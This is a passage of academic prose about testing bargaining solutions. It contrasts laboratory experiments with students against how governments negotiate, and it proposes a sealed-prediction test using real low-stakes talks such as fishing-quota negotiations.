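Governments also differ from students in ways that payments to subjects cannot reproduce. They answer to publics and armies, they remember earlier disputes, and their rival may use a concession against them later. The laboratory agreements took effect automatically, whereas a state cannot be sure that its rival will comply. A weak state might insist on equality more stubbornly than a student would, because accepting less could invite further demands, but it might also be less free to refuse an unequal offer.

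The most informative test short of a real broker would probably use real talks with lower stakes, such as negotiations over fishing quotas. Beforehand, each delegation could give a trusted third party its priorities and its estimate of what would happen without a deal. The third party would then compute each solution and seal the results until the talks ended, so analysts could no longer adjust the points to fit the outcome. Failed talks would count as well as successful ones. Afterwards, each delegation could say in confidence whether it would have accepted each computed deal. These answers would come from people who negotiate for governments, but they would still be hypothetical, and a delegation might misstate its priorities in case they leaked.
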